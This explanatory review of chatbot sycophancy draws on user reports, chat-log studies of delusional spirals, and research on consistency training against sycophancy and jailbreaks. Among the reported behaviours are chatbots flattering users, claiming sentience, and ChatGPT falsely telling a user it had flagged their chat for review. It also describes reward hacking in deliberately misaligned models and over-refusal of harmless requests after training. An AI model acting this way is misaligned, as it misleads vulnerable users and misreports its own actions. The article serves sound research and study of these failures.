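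| Asked with and without a hint of the answer they wanted | That the answer follows the hint | Which answer is right, if either |

One user tested ChatGPT by writing as an unstable person berating someone. ChatGPT first said that the person had lashed out. When the user, still in character, replied that they were that person and had been calm and tactical, ChatGPT praised them as collected and sharp. This resembles the reversed-view test, except that the user also defended the conduct, which may have contributed to the change.

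Comparing chatbots can also mislead people, because they may mistake bluntness for accuracy. One user switched to xAI's Grok and was pleased when it called an offensive joke rude, but that response is little evidence of how often Grok gets facts wrong.

Some users tried to prevent sycophancy. One recommended asking about the benefits and drawbacks of bananas rather than whether a banana had caused an allergic reaction, because the second question drew an answer that leaned towards allergy. Noshin and colleagues estimated from word counts that roughly 8% of the discussions concerned custom instructions for reducing sycophancy.

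Another user was confident in a project because ChatGPT had praised it, then lost all motivation when other people pointed out that the chatbot was built to please. Learning about the flattery removed the user's reason for confidence but wasn't evidence that the project was bad, so the user may have abandoned a good idea.

These posts can't show how common such detection is. The 54,014 users are about 0.5% of the forum's 11.2 million members, and many of them may not have written about sycophancy, since the search terms included words as general as "letter" and "upset". People who never suspected anything had no reason to post. Noshin and colleagues also note that Reddit's users are younger, more Western and more technically skilled than the general population. The researchers relied on users' accounts of their conversations, so they couldn't check whether a reply that someone called sycophantic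 was unwarranted.

### Chat logs from delusional spirals

Full conversations are better evidence than later descriptions of them. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined logs from 19 people who reported, or whose relatives reported, that chatbot use had harmed them psychologically. One of them died by suicide. The participants came from an online survey and the Human Line Project, a support group. Their logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, most of them with GPT-4o.

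The researchers defined 28 codes for what a message might contain, such as a suicidal thought or a chatbot's claim to be conscious, and used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to apply them. On a sample of 560 messages, Gemini matched the majority of human raters 78% of the time. The raters often disagreed with each other, so the rates below are rough.

| Code | Share of messages |
|---|---|
| The chatbot attributes grand significance to the user or the conversation | 37.5% of chatbot messages |
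| The chatbot summarizes what the user said to signal understanding | 36.3% of chatbot messages |
| The chatbot presents itself as sentient | 21.2% of chatbot messages |
| The user shows delusional thinking | 15.5% of user messages |

The paper gives the share of chatbot messages with signs of sycophancy as more than 70% in one place and more than 80% in another. Both figures include the summaries in the second row, which are common in ordinary helpful replies. Moore and colleagues had no comparison group of people who used chatbots heavily without harm, and they stress that many of their codes also fit harmless conversations. The claims of grand significance are stronger evidence of sycophancy, because few people's ideas deserve them.

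Outside evidence often failed to help, possibly for two reasons seen in the logs. The chatbots sometimes dismissed facts that users raised against their own beliefs, and some users excused the chatbot. One wrote that if the chatbot had lied, it hadn't known it was lying, and that a true friend wouldn't leave after one fight. This user noticed that something was wrong but treated it as a problem in a friendship, not as a reason to doubt the chatbot's other statements.

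Moore and colleagues can't tell whether sycophancy caused the delusions. For example, conversations lasted about twice as long after messages expressing romantic interest, but people who are already absorbed may be more likely both to send such messages and to keep talking.

### Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks

Two of the most widely reported cases involve men who challenged ChatGPT themselves. Eugene Torres, a 42-year-old accountant, had used it for office work before asking about the theory that reality is a simulation. According to eWeek, summarizing an investigation by *The New York Times*, ChatGPT told him he was one of the "souls seeded into false systems to wake them from within". When Torres later confronted it, ChatGPT told him it had lied.

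Such a confession is weak evidence, because a chatbot that agrees with its user will also agree with an accusation. Torres could have received the same admission even if the accusation was unfair. Gruber (2025), a technology blogger, argues that the *Times* showed ChatGPT feeding Torres's delusions but offered no evidence that the chatbot had caused them.

The case of Allan Brooks, a recruiter in Ontario, is better documented. Milton (2026) describes in *Man vs. Machine* how Brooks asked ChatGPT about the number pi on 6 May 2025, a week after OpenAI had withdrawn the flattering update. ChatGPT still agreed with users a great deal after the rollback. Over the next three weeks, Brooks came to believe he had discovered a kind of mathematics that could break the world's encryption, and he wrote to security agencies to warn them.

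Brooks suspected flattery long before he stopped. Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues report in a summary of the case that he asked ChatGPT whether it was "just hyping" him up, and that it assured him more than fifty times that his discovery was real. He once told it that it had become a "hype man". It agreed, which comforted him for a while, and he carried on. Although he had noticed the tendency and named it, he didn't discount what ChatGPT told him about the mathematics.

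Repeating the question to ChatGPT didn't help Brooks, because each reply came from the same long conversation, which was full of signs of what he hoped to hear. Four friends were enthusiastic, but his brother thought Brooks had delusions of grandeur. ChatGPT supplied reasons why the brother might not understand.

Consulting a second chatbot didn't help at first either. Brooks described his theory to Google's Gemini, which replied that if it were viable, he would be a modern Einstein. The reply didn't endorse the theory, but it sounded like support. Brooks later realized that his questions had been leading, so on 24 May he opened a new conversation, presented the discovery as hypothetical and asked how likely it was to be wrong. Gemini replied that the chance of it being real was close to zero. He then spent half an hour passing messages between the two chatbots until ChatGPT's claims collapsed.

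The second question asked for the odds of being wrong, which may have invited doubt just as the first question invited praise. Gemini's answer was correct, but a chatbot that merely followed the user's mood could also have given it. Brooks had some independent evidence by then. Michigan Public's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026) reports that his certainty had begun to weaken when the authorities he contacted didn't reply. Their silence was ambiguous outcome feedback, because busy officials might ignore a true warning as well as a false one.

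Another user, James, who lives in New York State, had spent $900 on equipment to free what he believed was a conscious ChatGPT. He was a few paragraphs into a newspaper article about Brooks when he recognized what had happened to him. Each man had believed that he was on a unique mission with the chatbot, a claim that is hard to refute from inside one conversation but less convincing once a stranger has heard much the same thing. Both men now help run the Human Line group, which has around 200 members.

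These accounts have limits as evidence. Brooks is suing OpenAI, and people who realized a chatbot had misled them are easier to interview than people who didn't. The news stories and the chat-log study also overlap, because some of the study's 19 participants had already appeared in the press.

### Fixed mistakes in deployed chatbots

Users also notice habits that a chatbot shows to everyone. One Reddit user had seen so many opening compliments from ChatGPT that they now skipped straight to the content. Skipping the praise does not correct for any agreement with the user in the content itself.

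In a famous example of a consistent error, people found in 2024 that several leading chatbots tended to count two r's in "strawberry" instead of three. Language models process text in chunks that are usually longer than a letter, which makes spelling questions harder for them than they look. Anyone could reproduce the mistake and check it by counting the letters, so it spread as a joke. People who had heard of it could count letters themselves, and newer models answer correctly. But knowing about this mistake did little to help people predict errors on subjects other than spelling.

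The error in this example is also unusually easy to catch, because everyone who asks can see the right answer. If a chatbot instead gave everyone the wrong deadline for a tax form, most people would believe it. Someone who missed the deadline and complained would describe a single wrong answer, unaware that thousands of others had received it too. Reports of consistent errors may therefore look like reports of isolated ones until somebody collects them. Noshin and colleagues searched for words associated with flattery, and Moore and colleagues recruited people who had suffered harm, so neither study can show whether users notice mirroring errors more often than consistent ones.

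Sometimes even an expert can't tell from a conversation whether an answer is wrong, let alone which kind of error it is. After Brooks demanded that ChatGPT report itself, it told him repeatedly that it had flagged their conversation for human review at OpenAI. Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, describes how Steven Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, read the full exchange. Adler knew that ChatGPT had lacked this ability when he worked there, but found the claim so convincing that he wondered whether OpenAI had since added it. He asked the company, which told him it had not. ChatGPT may have made the claim because Brooks wanted to hear it, or it may have said the same to anyone who asked. To find out, someone would have had to ask it again without the demand.

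## Training models to be consistent

Someone who suspects that a chatbot gave an answer only to please them can ask again without revealing what they hope to hear. Consistency training uses the same comparison. A developer records how the model answers a question when the user states no view, then trains it to give the same answer when the user does state one. Nobody has to supply the correct answer, which saves work, but the method doesn't check whether the recorded answer is true.

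### How the training works

James Chua and colleagues introduced *bias-augmented consistency training* (BCT) in 2024. It uses pairs of prompts. The *clean* prompt contains only a question, such as "Which planet is hottest? (A) Mercury (B) Venus". The *wrapped* prompt puts a cue in front of the same question, such as "I think the answer is A." The training has four steps:

1. The developer gives the model the clean prompt and saves its answer. Suppose it answers "B".
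2. The developer pairs this saved answer with the wrapped prompt.
3. The training software calculates how likely the model is to give the saved answer in reply to the wrapped prompt.
4. The software adjusts the model's parameters to make that answer more likely, and moves on to the next pair.

The quantity that training tries to reduce, known as the *loss*, is

loss = −Σ log *p*(*y*ₜ | wrapped prompt, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁),

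where *y*ₜ is the *t*-th token (chunk of text) of the saved answer and *p* is the probability the model gives it. For a one-letter answer, the sum has a single term. If the model has a 20% chance of answering "B" after the user suggests A, the loss is 1.61. If training raises that chance to 90%, the loss falls to 0.11.

*Activation consistency training* (ACT) acts on the model's hidden states instead of its answers. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers for every token. ACT trains the model to produce nearly the same numbers for the wrapped prompt as it originally did for the clean one:

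loss = average over *t* and *l* of ‖*h*(*t*, *l*, wrapped) − *h*₀(*t*, *l*, clean)‖²,

where *h* is the list of numbers for token *t* after layer *l*, *h*₀ is the same list in the model before training, and ‖ ‖² adds up the squared differences. The average covers only the tokens that both prompts share at the end. In the example, these are the question and its options, because the cue has no counterpart in the clean prompt. ACT doesn't use the model's answers at all.

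Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) introduced ACT in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. They first tested the idea by copying the hidden states from a clean prompt into a small model, Gemma 2 2B, while it processed the wrapped version. The model then resisted the user's wrong suggestion 86% of the time, up from 49%. Copying the states at one layer raised the figure only to 65%, so they trained all the layers.

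### Results on Gemini 2.5 Flash

Irpan and colleagues trained several models on science and reasoning questions in which the user preferred a wrong answer. They then tested the models on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, with and without a wrong suggestion from the user.

| | Gemini 2.5 Flash: resisted the wrong suggestion | Gemini 2.5 Flash: correct with no suggestion | Gemma 3 27B: resisted the wrong suggestion | Gemma 3 27B: correct with no suggestion |
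|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 86.0% | 90.3% | 67.8% | 81.4% |
| After BCT | 89.2% | 89.1% | 79.5% | 82.3% |
| After ACT | 86.7% | 87.8% | 80.1% | 83.3% |

BCT's gain on Gemini was small but larger than the margin of error. ACT's gain was within the margin of error, and ACT also lowered Gemini's accuracy on ordinary questions by 2.5 points. Gemma, which gave in much more often before training, improved by about 12 points with either method.

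Gemini still had room to improve. If its ordinary mistakes were spread evenly over the three wrong options, it would pick the suggested one by accident about 3% of the time. Before training, it picked that option 14% of the time, so the cue accounted for roughly 11 percentage points, and BCT removed about a third of those. Gemini 2.5 Flash is an old model and ran with its step-by-step reasoning turned off, so these figures may not apply to the leading models of 2026.

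One advantage of BCT is that the model writes its own training answers. When the researchers instead trained Gemini on answers that an older model, GPT-3.5, had written for the same purpose, Gemini's accuracy on ordinary questions fell to 66.4%.

BCT had a much larger effect on *jailbreaks*, prompts that disguise a harmful request to get past a model's safety training. On one set of jailbreaks, the success rate against Gemini fell from 67.8% to 2.9%. But Gemini also refused more harmless requests that looked harmful. On one set of these requests, the share it answered fell from 98.1% to 73.1%. The researchers had not tried to prevent such refusals, and expect that adding suitable training examples would reduce them.

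### The target is the model's own answer

The answer that BCT saves may be wrong. Irpan and colleagues note that their methods assume the model behaves well on clean prompts, and that training could otherwise make it consistently unsafe. In the jailbreak experiments, they avoided this by keeping only the harmful requests that the model had refused when asked directly. A similar filter for factual questions would need an answer key, and a developer who has one could train the model on the correct answers instead. Irpan and colleagues contrast BCT and ACT with an earlier method that used correct labels and did not enforce consistency on questions the model gets wrong.

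Suppose Ana tells a mirroring model that Mercury is the hottest planet, and Ben tells it that Venus is. The effect of consistency training on its answers depends on the answer it gives when nobody states a view.

| Answer when nobody states a view | Before training: Ana / Ben | After training: Ana / Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Venus | Mercury × / Venus | Venus / Venus |
| Mercury | Mercury × / Venus | Mercury × / Mercury × |

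If the model's default answer is Venus, training corrects the answer Ana gets. If the default is Mercury, Ana gets the same wrong answer as before, and Ben, who used to get the right answer, now gets the wrong one too. The user-mirroring error has become a consistent one. Ana's and Ben's answers now agree, so comparing them can no longer alert either of them to the error. Training doesn't change errors the model already made with every user, and tests that only repeat or reword the question still don't catch them.

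Whether training raises average accuracy depends on how often users are right. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right when users state no view, 50 when they always suggest a wrong answer, and 90 when they always suggest the right one. If a share *r* of their suggestions is right, the model gets 50 + 40*r* questions right. A fully invariant model, which answers as if it had seen no suggestion, always gets 80 right.

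| Share of users' suggestions that are right | Correct before training | Correct with full invariance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70 | 80 |
| 75% | 80 | 80 |
| 90% | 86 | 80 |

Full invariance therefore raises average accuracy only if users' suggestions are right less than 75% of the time.

Above that point, the invariant model may still be the better adviser. A user who is right on 90 questions out of 100 would do worse by copying either model than by trusting their own judgement, but a second opinion could help them find their 10 mistakes. Suppose the questions have yes-or-no answers and the invariant model's errors are independent of the user's. The model then disagrees with the user on 26 questions, including 8 of the user's 10 mistakes. If the user looks up those 26, their score rises to 98. The mirroring model disagrees on only 14 questions, including 5 of the mistakes, so looking those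 up raises the score to 95.

The mirroring model's extra accuracy doesn't help here because it comes from echoing the user. Using the invariant model catches three more mistakes but requires 12 more look-ups.

### Training models that already agree too much

Consistency training spreads whatever a model does by default, so it could make a model with bad defaults worse. Africa and Mani tested this at the UK AI Security Institute for *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026). They built 108 deliberately misaligned models, each with one of four faults, from seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

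Researchers produced sycophancy by training models on about 20 arithmetic examples in which a user gives the correct greatest common divisor of two numbers and the model confirms it. The models learned to confirm users' answers in general. If a user then claimed that the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 was 8, such a model would tend to agree, although the answer is 6.

Africa and Mani then applied seven consistency methods, including BCT and ACT. In the other five, the model writes its own training answers and a rule favours those that pass some check. One method has the model write three answers and keeps the one it rates most probable. Another has it write a draft and then an improved version. A third keeps an answer only if it matches the answer the model gives when asked to reason step by step or to use a different format.

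Sycophancy decreased in only 25% of 174 runs. With ACT, it decreased in 10% of 20 runs and rose by 18.8 percentage points on average. With BCT, it decreased in 35% of 20 runs and rose by 10.0 points on average. The proportion for BCT is low, but chance could explain it. Both methods almost always reduced two of the other faults, *reward hacking* and *emergent misalignment*. Reward hacking means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored instead of doing the task. In emergent misalignment, training on narrow bad examples, such as risky financial advice, makes a model behave badly more widely.

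Another reason for caution about the BCT and ACT results is that training may have damaged the models' general abilities, and some of the changes in their behaviour could be a side effect. After training, these models averaged 26% and 28% on MMLU, where random guessing would score 25%. Models trained with the other five methods averaged about 52%.

Africa and Mani think sycophancy grew because it is so uniform. Sycophantic answers followed a rigid template of validation and praise, whereas reward hacking took many forms. When they compared the training answers that a small and a large model produced for the same prompts, the two models' answers differed about ten times more for reward hacking than for sycophancy. Training a model to agree with itself favours behaviour that recurs and may weaken behaviour that varies from one attempt to the next.

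How a method selects answers can also matter. Suppose a model wrongly agrees with the user in half its attempts, and agreeing answers always get the higher score. If the method keeps the best-scoring of three attempts, it will keep an agreeing answer unless all three disagree, so the share of agreeing answers rises from 50% to 87.5% (1 − 0.5³). Africa and Mani prove more generally that keeping the top-scoring answer increases a fault if higher scores go with more of it, and reduces the fault if they go with less.

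When they measured the scores, however, most had little relation to misbehaviour, so selection can't explain most of their results, though it may have contributed to sycophancy. On average, training models on their own single most likely answers lowered sycophancy by 0.7 points, while the five methods that select or refine answers raised it by 4.1. This comparison is imperfect because most of the five also made the answers more random, and only one of the five differed significantly from training on the most likely answers.

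Africa and Mani attribute the conflict with the Gemini results to the models' starting points. Irpan and colleagues began with ordinary models whose answers to clean prompts were mostly not sycophantic, so training spread that behaviour. Africa and Mani's models were already sycophantic, and the answers they produced for training were often sycophantic too.

This fits the way consistency training works, but it is a less obvious explanation for BCT and ACT. A clean prompt that only asks for the greatest common divisor of two numbers contains no opinion for the model to agree with. Perhaps a model that has learned to confirm answers does so even when the user hasn't proposed one. Reading the answers to the clean prompts would show whether this happened.

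The danger may also be smaller for the models people actually use. A *base model* has only learned to continue text, while an instruction-tuned model has been trained further, usually with RLHF, to be a useful assistant. Consistency training raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, compared with an average change of −0.2 points in the instruction-tuned version. These figures come from one pair of models and leave out BCT and ACT. Developers might also apply consistency training before RLHF, when the model lacks the protection seen in the instruction-tuned version. Africa and Mani advise developers to reduce sycophancy first and to test the model again after consistency training.

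Africa and Mani acknowledge that it is unclear how well artificial models represent real ones. Their sycophantic models learned to agree from about 20 examples of one kind of sum. An ordinary chatbot's sycophancy comes mainly from human preferences about a huge range of conversations. It may be less uniform and so less likely to grow under consistency training.

### Correct suggestions lose influence too

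An ideal adviser would follow a user's suggestion when it is right and resist it when it is wrong. In the 80/50/90 example, such a model would get 90 questions right when users' suggestions were right and 80 when the suggestions were wrong, so it would never do worse than the invariant model. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) tested whether consistency training teaches models to do this.

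They trained two small models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on the same questions with BCT, ACT and two newer methods. *Attention consistency training* (AttCT) matches the model's attention, which determines how much it draws on each part of the question. *Rate-matching consistency training* (RMCT) rewards the model for giving the suggested answer about as often with the suggestion as without it.

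The table shows how often a wrong suggestion led the models to give the suggested answer, on questions that they answered correctly without one.

| | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49% | 56% |
| BCT | 12% | 35% |
| ACT | 24% | 24% |
| AttCT | 26% | 27% |
| RMCT | 9% | 4% |

All four methods made the models more resistant to wrong suggestions. To test the effect on correct suggestions, Gupta and colleagues took questions that the models got wrong on their own and suggested either the correct option or another wrong one. Before training, the models followed each kind of suggestion more than half the time, and after training they followed both far less often. The drop for correct suggestions ranged from 2 percentage points smaller to 7 points larger than the drop for wrong ones, depending on the method.

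Consistency training doesn't train a model to distinguish the two, because the model can minimize the loss by ignoring every suggestion. Some examples even train it to reject correct suggestions. The user was right in 239 of the 1,213 training examples, but Gemma's saved answer disagreed with the user in 144 of these, and Llama's in 114. Overall, only 45% of Gemma's saved answers and 53% of Llama's were correct, so BCT trained both models to repeat many of their own mistakes. A stronger model would make fewer mistakes on these questions, but training would still reinforce the ones it made.

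Gupta and colleagues used the answer key to try to make BCT distinguish correct suggestions from wrong ones. They kept the model's own answer when it was correct, replaced a wrong answer when the user's suggestion was right, and dropped the remaining examples. Both correct and wrong suggestions then kept more of their influence.

The effect of training also depended on where the suggestion appeared in the prompt. During training, it always came before the question. When it came at the very end instead, ACT and AttCT removed less than a tenth of the models' tendency to follow wrong suggestions, and BCT made Llama more likely to follow them than before training. RMCT on Llama kept its effect best. A model that no longer follows the suggestion in "I think it's Mercury. Which planet is hottest?" may still follow it when the user adds the opinion after the question. Varying the position during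 training made BCT work for suggestions at the end of the prompt too, but halved its effect on Llama when the suggestion came first.

Gupta and colleagues also looked at a few of the models' *attention heads*, components that move information from one part of the text to another. Earlier work had found that these heads carry a suggestion through to the answer. When Gupta and colleagues reset them to the state they have without a suggestion, 60 to 91% of the remaining errors caused by suggestions disappeared. Resetting random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%. Training had weakened the effect of suggestions, but the remaining errors still came mostly through these heads.

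Part of RMCT's apparent success on Gemma came from a bias toward answering "D". After training, Gemma answered "D" to 54% of questions that came without a suggestion. A model that favours D will often resist a suggestion of A, B or C, whatever the question is. At several training settings, Gemma gave the same answer almost every time, which made its answers consistent but useless.

These experiments used two small models that answered with a single letter, and the researchers had not planned to compare correct and wrong suggestions. But the finding follows from what the training rewards, so it may well hold for larger models. Gupta and colleagues point to a more promising approach by Qian Wang and colleagues, who made suggestions correct half the time and rewarded the model for correct answers. Their models' performance did not drop when the suggestion was right. This approach needs questions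 with known answers, a requirement that consistency training was meant to avoid.

### The case for optimizing self-consistency

Pres and colleagues make the case for training models directly for consistency. Ordinary training scores one answer at a time, so it can't express the requirement that two answers should fit together. They propose a function φ that looks at several prompts and answers at once. For sycophancy, it compares two prompts that ask the same thing but reveal different preferences. If the answers mean the same, φ is 0, and if they don't, it is −1. Training could then maximize

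ordinary objective + λ × (average of φ),

where λ sets how much consistency counts. If a model gives contradictory answers to half of the pairs, the average of φ is −0.5.

They argue that judging whether two answers agree is easier than writing a good answer from scratch, and that language models can do this on a large scale. Their proposal also covers more than BCT, because φ can compare answers to different questions. Suppose a model gives every user the answer that Mercury is the hottest planet, but also answers that Venus is hotter than Mercury. BCT would leave both answers unchanged, whereas a test of logical consistency would find the contradiction. Such a test could expose some consistent errors that no rewording of a single question would reveal. It wouldn't show which answer was wrong, though, so training might remove the contradiction by changing the correct one.

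Pres and colleagues don't want models to be perfectly consistent. They warn that a model could avoid contradicting itself by giving overcautious, unhelpful answers, so they recommend training for consistency alongside ordinary objectives that reward helpful and specific answers, or adding it afterwards with a limit on how much the model can change. They also accept that consistency could make a model too rigid where context matters, and say researchers still need to find out when this happens.

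They see the main benefits as predictability and easier auditing. In their view, a model that could consistently explain its own behaviour would be worth having "even at some cost to raw accuracy", because people could use it where current systems are too brittle to trust. This assumes that the auditor has the right answers.

Neither Africa and Mani nor Gupta and colleagues refute this proposal, because most of the methods they tested lacked an ordinary objective that rewards correct answers. Their results do suggest that in the combined version, the ordinary objective has to push the model towards the truth, and the consistency term then makes it give the same answers, true or false, to other users and wordings.

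The proposal also depends on which differences between prompts φ should ignore. Ana already knows her own opinion that Mercury is the hottest planet, so an adviser can leave it out. If she adds evidence, such as a table of measured temperatures, the answer should be free to change. Anyone who automatically creates millions of training pairs must reliably separate opinions from evidence, or the model will learn to ignore good reasons too.

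OpenAI made a similar distinction in the February 2025 version of its Model Spec, a public document that describes how its models should behave. Under that version, the factual content of an answer to an objective question should not depend on how the user phrases the question. The model could adapt its tone and acknowledge why the user might hold a view. It could also change its position for a good reason, but not solely to agree. A model that wrongly told everyone Mercury was the hottest planet would satisfy this rule, although it would break the document's separate rule against factual errors.

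### Consistent answers that track something other than truth

Some researchers have hoped that a strict enough test of consistency would single out the truth. In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues proposed a way to find what a language model knows without using any correct answers. They present each yes-or-no question twice, once with the answer "yes" attached and once with "no". They then search the model's hidden states for a pattern that assigns each version a probability, *p*(yes) and *p*(no), and minimizes

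[*p*(yes) + *p*(no) − 1]² + [the smaller of *p*(yes) and *p*(no)]².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its opposite. The second term rules out giving both versions a probability of 50% every time.

The truth satisfies both conditions, but in 2023 Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues proved that any feature that divides questions into two groups can satisfy them too. For example, if *p*(yes) is 1 and *p*(no) is 0 for every question to which most people would say yes, and the reverse for every other question, the formula gives exactly zero, the best possible score. The score is also zero if the questions are divided by whether Ana would say yes, or by whether they mention an animal. In one experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, the prompts included the opinion of a fictional character, and the search tended to find that opinion instead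 of the correct answer.

Requiring a model to give every user the same answer rules out some of these alternatives, such as echoing the current user. It doesn't rule out answering according to what people in general believe.

Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described a closely related problem in 2021. They imagined training a model to answer questions about information it has learned, with people judging the answers. The model might learn to report that information, or it might become a *human simulator*, which answers with what a person would believe after looking at the available evidence. Both kinds of model give the same answers on examples that people can judge correctly, so those examples don't show which kind the training has produced.

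A human simulator would give Ana and Ben the same answer whatever they said they believed, so BCT would have nothing to correct. The simulator's errors would be consistent, but they would occur on the questions people tend to get wrong. If most people thought the Great Wall of China was visible from the Moon, the simulator would give everyone that answer. In the worst case, consistency training could replace a model that repeats each user's beliefs with one that repeats what most people believe.

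Tests of logical consistency across many questions might catch a simulator that copied people's contradictions along with their beliefs, but they wouldn't catch one that imitated a careful person whose mistaken beliefs were consistent with each other.

This is a theoretical possibility, and the experiments with BCT and ACT were not designed to detect it. Researchers could look for it by checking whether a model's errors move closer to popular misconceptions during consistency training. They could start with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer wrongly because of a false belief.
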